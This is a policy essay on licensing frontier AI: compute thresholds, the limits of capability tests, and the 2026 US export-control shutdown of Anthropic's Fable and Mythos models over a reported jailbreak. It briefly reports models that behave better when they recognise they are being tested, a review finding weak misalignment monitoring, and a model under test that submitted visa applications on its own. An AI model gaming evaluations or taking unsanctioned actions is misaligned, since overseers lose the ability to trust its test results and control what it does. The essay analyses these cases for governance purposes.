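Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the question as open but still recommends that any license for weights include First Amendment protections. The usual model for these protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To forbid a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect it, and the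 court must rule promptly. Later cases also require standards clear enough that officials cannot refuse permission just because they dislike the applicant.

If a court had treated weights as speech, the federal licensing bill of 2024 would have had trouble meeting these requirements, because its reviews and appeals could have taken nine months before a judge heard the case. A better procedure might give officials 30 days to approve publication or go to court, and let the judge see sensitive evidence about weapons in private.

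The burden of proof is harder to fix. Licensing normally puts it on the developer, but the *Freedman* rule would make the government show that the model is dangerous. A law could still require the developer to hand over its test results, but if they were inconclusive, the government would probably lose and the developer could publish the weights. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. A rule that satisfied the courts might therefore block a release only when there was already strong evidence of danger.

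## Does training compute still track capability?

Compute thresholds rely on training compute as a proxy for capability. At any given time, the most capable models are usually among those that took a lot of compute to train. But the compute needed for any particular ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, keeps falling, so a fixed statutory threshold gradually comes to correspond to more capable models than it did when legislators chose it. How much this matters depends on how fast the required compute falls and whether new dangers still appear first in the largest training runs.

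### How a model can outperform its compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with fewer operations by changing the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts the weights, or the data. People call this algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for much of it. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses 49 billion parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a newer model using 8 to 16 billion performed about as well before post-training (the further training that follows the main run), partly because of better-chosen data. Training the newer model takes between a sixth and a third as many operations per token.

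Post-training can also replace much of pre-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses rounded figures to explain what reasoning models changed. A developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same overall performance with $20 million and $2 million. California and the EU both count post-training compute, but that barely helps here because the total still falls by almost nine-tenths.

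A finished model can also do more if it works longer, by reasoning through more steps or attempting a problem many times. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 2 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* gives an average cost of $0.94 per task for Kimi K3, and at that price 100 attempts would cost about $94. Repetition helps most where success is easy to check, as with an exploit, and much less with a pathogen, which someone would have to grow and test. Ansari writes, as an illustration and not a measurement, that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a single pass may need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute at inference.

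Distillation lets a developer skip much of the training that a stronger model needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. Developers with few chips have good reason to try it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation can give an existing ability to a model trained below a legal compute threshold, but only after someone has trained a stronger model with that ability.

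### How fast the required compute falls

Anson Ho and others made the best-known historical estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by fitting a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho has since conceded a serious weakness in the method, which assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms and data at any one time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower.

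Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different method. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the benefit of extra compute, and b the quality of the training recipe. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation applied one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays fixed, the required compute therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k. The Llama 2 models alone would give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20.

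Other researchers measure progress differently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute used to train a model to a capability level that an earlier model had already reached. Epoch AI's February 2026 estimate is a judgment based on a survey of earlier work.

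| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
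| MIRI | Catching up to a known level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |

The catch-up rate is the most relevant rate for a legislator, because a known dangerous ability is just as dangerous in a copy as in the original. It is also among the hardest to measure, because the trend lines often run through only a handful of models and a developer that trains specifically for benchmarks will appear more efficient than it is. The yearly fall is probably at least twofold, but the evidence doesn't justify a much more precise estimate.

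### Gains that depend on scale

All these figures assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for everybody. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this is wrong for the most important improvements. They removed innovations from small language models and measured how much more compute the models needed. Together, the innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. But the benefit of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with model size. It needed 8 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, at one level of performance and 29 times less at a higher one.

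By extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, researchers could explain a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size with the amount of data, both of which help large models more than small ones. If so, developers with small budgets gained far less from a decade of progress, and small models may fall below a threshold more slowly, than the headline rates imply.

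The finding also casts doubt on simple forecasts. Every leading language model already uses a transformer or something close to it, so a rate measured against the LSTM can keep rising even if nobody improves on the compute efficiency of 2026 models. Only improvements over those models matter for a threshold chosen this year. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to runs more than ten thousand times larger. They also did not test changes to data or post-training, where much of the recent progress seems to have happened.

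*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. The earlier switch to transformers cannot explain this drop, because they were already standard in 2022.

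### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the required compute halves every h months, then after t months it is

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h)

With a halving time of 8 months, 10²⁶ falls to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three halvings, or 24 months. The table shows the same calculation for the slow end of the 2024 estimate and for Epoch AI's best guess, which is equivalent to a halving time of 3.6 months.

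| Halving time | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.6 months | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

A model with this ability could be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about four years at the slow rate, 27 months at the middle rate, and one year at the fast rate. Such models would fall below California's threshold almost at once. If the ability first appeared in a much larger run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a model below California's threshold could match it after about 33, 19 or 8 months at the same rates.

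The price of training a model with a given capability also falls. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million. Two years later, at the middle rate and with cheaper chips, the same capability would cost roughly $4.5 million.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are nowhere near the frontier, as Kumar and Manning forecast, and misses a growing number that have the abilities legislators were worried about. Raising the threshold would exempt more harmless models but also more dangerous small ones, while lowering it would cover more of both.

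### Hooker's critique and the veto of S.B. 1047

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the fullest case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds do not account for what developers can do with a model at inference. In Ansari's summary, more training compute does not always bring more risk.

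Hooker also thought that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats such jumps as a good reason to watch large models closely. They are, but they also support Hooker's view, because nobody can use them to predict whether the next dangerous jump will come at 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

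Governor Newsom made a similar argument when vetoing S.B. 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

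The point about small models was sound, and the decay calculation strengthens it. But it is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. The complaint about high-risk settings is weaker, because a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack is not working in a setting that a regulator can list in advance. In the month of the veto, Newsom requested a report, in which Bommasani and colleagues later called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised the state to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. He then signed S.B. 53, a year after the veto, with the same 10²⁶ figure.

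### Do new abilities still appear first in the largest runs?

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that small models catch up. But they argue that the developers with the most compute will still reach new dangerous abilities first, because better algorithms help them too, and that this lead gives everyone else time to prepare.

The best support for this reply is Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explained only about a third of the differences in score across all 809 models, but 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since Moonshot came closer to the frontier largely by building a bigger model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, against 1 trillion in the earlier model described in *Kimi K2* (2025), and *On Kimi K3* argues that its practical performance is about what one would expect from a Chinese model of that size.

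However, the frontier result is based on very few models. Mertens and colleagues decomposed the scores of the best model early in their study period, Llama 2 70B, and the best one at the end, GPT-4.5. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, was better than GPT-4.5 and probably took less compute to train.

The table compares some models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and Ho and colleagues' capability scores. The frontier rises by about 0.55 a year on their scale. The table leaves out models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, because those estimates already assume that compute tracks capability.

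| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | No | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Probably not | 2.22 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | Probably below 10²⁵ | No | 2.47 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Unclear | 2.26 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 10²⁶ | Borderline | 2.65 |

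Compute was a poor guide to capability within this group. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest known training run, yet GPT-5 beat it with about a fifth of the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had. OpenAI's o4-mini is harder for defenders of compute thresholds to explain, because it scored nearly as well as Grok 4 and was probably below even the European threshold. The benchmarks may overstate its overall ability, since they lean toward mathematics and reasoning, where small reasoning models do well. But some of the same skills would matter to a regulator worried about cyberattacks.

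On this evidence, a very large training run is neither necessary nor sufficient for a leading model. The leading models do all come from developers with a great deal of compute, much of which goes into experiments rather than the final run. This favors the defenders' claim about who reaches new abilities first, but it is a better argument for a threshold that applies to companies than for one that applies to models.

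Epoch AI expects developers to return to larger training runs, because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months and would soon stop being a small part of the total. That return would strengthen the link between training compute and capability again, though public data can't yet confirm it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the newer capability index described in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but outsiders don't know how much compute either model took.

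Defenders also point out that officials can change the threshold. The European Commission can do so without a new act of Parliament. According to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, policymakers were already considering an update after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025. The threshold was still the same in September 2026, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP, as Erben and colleagues propose, would exempt many ordinary models, but it would also exempt any model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that matched the capability of an earlier dangerous one.

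### Replacements for a fixed number

A threshold relative to the frontier solves only the problem of growing numbers of covered models. If a law covered models above one-tenth of the largest training run so far, and that run was Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After two years of fivefold annual growth, it would be 1.25 × 10²⁷. Over the same period, at the middle rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵, a hundredth of the new threshold. Such a rule is a reasonable way to find new dangers, but it is almost useless for controlling dangers that are already known.

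Duties on inference would address what compute thresholds leave out. A cloud company could have to check the identity of heavy users, keep records, and stop accounts that appear to be running attacks. Ansari examined 20 measures for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that commercial technology already exists for 15. However, the measures work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has modest skills. None was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models, and they largely fail to reach open-weight models on private machines. A limit on the amount of inference would also be a poor trigger, because a law firm summarizing a million documents might use far more than a hacker making 100 attempts at one exploit. Inference compute is therefore probably a worse sign of danger than training compute. Checking individual requests would be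 more accurate but would considerably reduce privacy.

A capability threshold is the most direct substitute for a compute threshold, and the American executive order of June 2026 uses one, a classified benchmark. Better algorithms don't make it less effective, because a model that can build a weapon meets the threshold however little compute was used to train it.

Capability tests require a model to test, and by the time one exists, a spy may have stolen weights that the law did not yet protect. Testing at intervals during training would reduce the delay. Developers can also forecast capabilities from smaller models, though these forecasts are least reliable for sudden jumps in capability.

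Capability thresholds have another problem, which is that a model can do more when it is given more computation at inference. A developer might test a model with $10 of computation per task and find that it fails, while an attacker who spends $1,000 succeeds. A law would have to specify a budget for the tests, and officials would have to raise it as inference became cheaper, so a capability threshold also goes out of date, although more slowly than a compute threshold.

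Compute thresholds work better when combined with capability tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt dangerous training runs, which requires a trigger that works before training ends. The paper proposes compute as that trigger, and would lower the threshold, with a margin for error, whenever a model reached a set score on broad tests with less compute than earlier models. Officials could then base changes to the threshold on test results instead of guesses about the rate of progress. However, after a few years of rapid progress the threshold might cover hundreds of models, and regulators would need a simple way to exempt those that tests showed to be harmless.

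### The missing data

Better statistics cannot make up for missing basic figures such as training compute. For example, Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch later wrote that GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest several times as much compute.

A confidential registry like the one Hadfield proposes could fix much of this if developers had to report compute separately for pre-training, post-training and synthetic data, and name any stronger model they distilled. Government testers would then run the same dangerous-capability tests on every model, including those well below the threshold, at several inference budgets. Researchers could also retrain older designs at larger scales, with old and new data, to test whether the results of Gundlach and colleagues hold for runs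 that matter.

Two facts about each dangerous ability would be enough to judge a threshold: whether the first model to have the ability was above it, and how many months passed before a model below it caught up. If the first models are nearly always above the threshold and the gap is two years, the law gives defenders a useful warning. If the gap is three months, or a model below the threshold, like o4-mini, is the first to have the ability, compute should be used for little more than deciding which companies have to file a report.

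## Can a licensing authority judge models well and fairly?

If training compute is an unreliable guide to danger, officials have to rely on tests, and someone has to decide which results are good enough. A licensing authority might be unable to tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones, or it might use its power to reward friends and punish critics. The US government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 offers evidence on both risks, even though Congress had passed no licensing law for AI.

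### What tests can establish

Guha and colleagues examined whether licensing and three other kinds of AI regulation were feasible, and warned that a rule can miss the harm it targets or advance one public goal while undermining another. Conflicts between goals are hard to avoid in licensing because an official must make a single decision about a model that does many things. A filter that stops more hackers also stops more people who repair software, and no test can determine how many blocked repairs are acceptable for each attack prevented.

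Even when everyone agrees on the danger, showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. If testers make n independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 attempts that is 0.1 percent, but attackers who made a million similar attempts could still succeed about 1,000 times. Real attackers will also try methods that the testers never thought of.

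Missed dangerous models and false alarms both add up when an authority reviews many models. Suppose it receives 40 applications, two of them for dangerous models, and uses a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the models it holds back will be safe. It also has a 19 percent chance of clearing at least one dangerous model. Such a test is good enough for deciding which models need a closer look, but it is a poor basis for final refusals.

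Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks. If it recognizes four-fifths of its tests and behaves well in those, testers will measure a rate of only 1 percent.

An October 2026 review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, shows how much skilled outsiders can establish. METR examined Anthropic's argument, in its risk report, that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models with aims their developer did not intend) was unlikely as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples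 that were left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had looked.

An official with METR's skills could have made a sensible decision about those models, given access to the confidential examples. A more capable model would have been harder to judge, because the models' limited ability was the main reason for thinking the risk was low.

Governments could hire such evaluators or leave the work to private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one developer's policy blueprint, points out that there are only about five frontier labs. With so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It would also make the government less dependent on companies that have economic reasons to advertise how powerful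 their models are, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes.

### The executive order of June 2

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's standards institute announced a multi-agency task force on testing models before release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. A draft executive order that month would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order President Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days.

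Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while still developing the model. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and officials choose together. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

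Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in "this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. That limit applies only to the section itself, and the order expressly preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden saw some practical pressure on companies to take part. A company that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to other companies' models. The order contained no penalty for staying out, though, and it gave no role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

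### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the release and received its approval, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

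Three days later, on a Friday at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export either model anywhere or to give access to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

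Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The Commerce Department can send one without first writing a public regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department fairly regularly uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

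In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller explanation from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. A trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that Sacks considered serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. On this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government used export controls as a last resort. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want Fable shut down.

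Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. According to Anthropic, the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

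The two accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act before the letter arrived. Reuters' source said the administration contacted the company that same Friday. If the request to fix the model came then, Anthropic had at most a few hours to respond.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions that weekend. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a license. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 had more safeguards but stayed blocked, presumably because anyone could sign up for it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return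 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. Reuters, as cited by DW, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks and fix them. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He used the word "approve" even though an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

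### Did officials judge the risk correctly?

The important technical question was whether the jailbreak let people do anything they could not already do with other models. Anthropic tested this and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws Fable had found. In one case Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, which is small and much older.

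If these results are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with access to the report and the models could repeat the comparison. In July, members of Congress asked about the government's own analysis. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He said the department makes such assessments at CAISI but gave no results, according to S&P Global (2026).

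CAISI's reported findings make the decision harder to understand. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that includes the safeguards in place on June 12, the government's own specialists thought highly of the same safeguards whose weakness had prompted the shutdown. They may have reached that view only after the shutdown, which would suggest that the Commerce Department acted before its evaluators had finished.

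There was a reasonable case for pausing Fable, but only for a few days while somebody compared it with other models. On June 12 officials could not rule out that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one, and a short pause does much less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. But Fable stayed offline for almost three weeks, even though on the day of the letter Anthropic had already named GPT-5.5 as able to do the same things.

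As a remedy, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It now blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the original behavior was as routine as Anthropic claims, the classifier made the product worse for programmers while adding little to public safety.

There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Fable jailbreak would score low on added ability and breadth. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since asking a model to fix code is an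 obvious thing to try. An authority that averaged the four scores could therefore rate a harmless jailbreak as moderately serious. It would make more sense to count the other criteria only if the jailbreak adds substantial ability.

On the available evidence, the government probably overestimated the danger. The mistake shows the value of requiring officials to make the relevant comparison before, or immediately after, they block a model. That comparison was fairly simple, so the mistake does not show that officials can never judge models.

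### Is access to a model an export?

Export law deals mainly with goods and technical information that cross a border. But when someone abroad uses Fable, the weights stay on a server and only questions and answers travel. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows is-informed letters when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

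Critics say the letter is too broad because it uses a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to cut off every foreigner. They also doubt that using a model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power.

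The government's best reply is that a foreign lab could distill Fable through ordinary access, which might transfer much of the technology after all. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreign national as a deemed export.

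Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of a model's outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. This could justify a ban on those outputs, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block the outputs, which was the fact in dispute.

The law supports controls on the weights much better than controls on ordinary use. But a control on the weights alone would have let Fable's customers keep their access while denying access to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

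House members also questioned the procedure. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested all models against the same standard. Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

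On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The withdrawal a week later removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the case.

### Approval by request

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone but limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable. The administration cleared a broad launch twelve days later.

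Officials had not sent OpenAI an is-informed letter, but the company had just seen what happened to a competitor. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order.

The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what thresholds it used or who the trusted partners were. Only a few companies attended the briefing. Smaller and open-source developers worried that the rules would favor the large companies that helped shape them.

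The White House then turned to self-regulation. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* identifies it as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the results. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord's text left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

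In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the task force took its first action, telling companies to report and immediately fix any such rogue behavior. It adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

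The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force and the six companies agreed on December 3 that each company would hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are standards to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may not want to displease a client.

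### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive policy group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It says they let the president set the standards for frontier models, choose who gets early access to them, and decide when companies may release them. The export controls served as an implicit threat, so the scheme was voluntary in name only.

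The charge is right about the June 12 letter, which did require a license, though for exports rather than for release itself. It is also persuasive about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI delayed a planned launch to wait for the government's agreement. Kessler's remark about tools makes it hard to believe that companies felt free to refuse. The charge fits the September accord less well, because the accord does not require approval for any release and itself sets no penalty for companies that break their promises.

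The group also describes how a president could abuse such a system. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, and there is no evidence that any has happened.

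Other evidence also suggests that the government may have singled out Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the government put it on a national-security blacklist. When the June letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, the administration lifted the controls within three weeks, and it also delayed OpenAI's model. Retaliation is possible, but the public record does not establish it. Publishing the test results and the standard would have let outsiders check whether the government had treated Anthropic like other companies.

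### What a statute would change

The episode was a poor test of licensing because Anthropic lacked the procedural protections that the failed Senate bill of 2024 would have provided. If it had received detailed written reasons on June 12, it could have answered them point by point. A hearing a few days later could have considered whether Fable's results went beyond those of GPT-5.5, and the evidence on that question might well have ended the shutdown in the first week.

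A statute would also make unequal treatment easier to prove. A company that lost its license could point to a competitor's approval and ask a court why the same test results had led to different decisions. With private letters and unpublished thresholds, a company usually cannot know how its competitors were treated.

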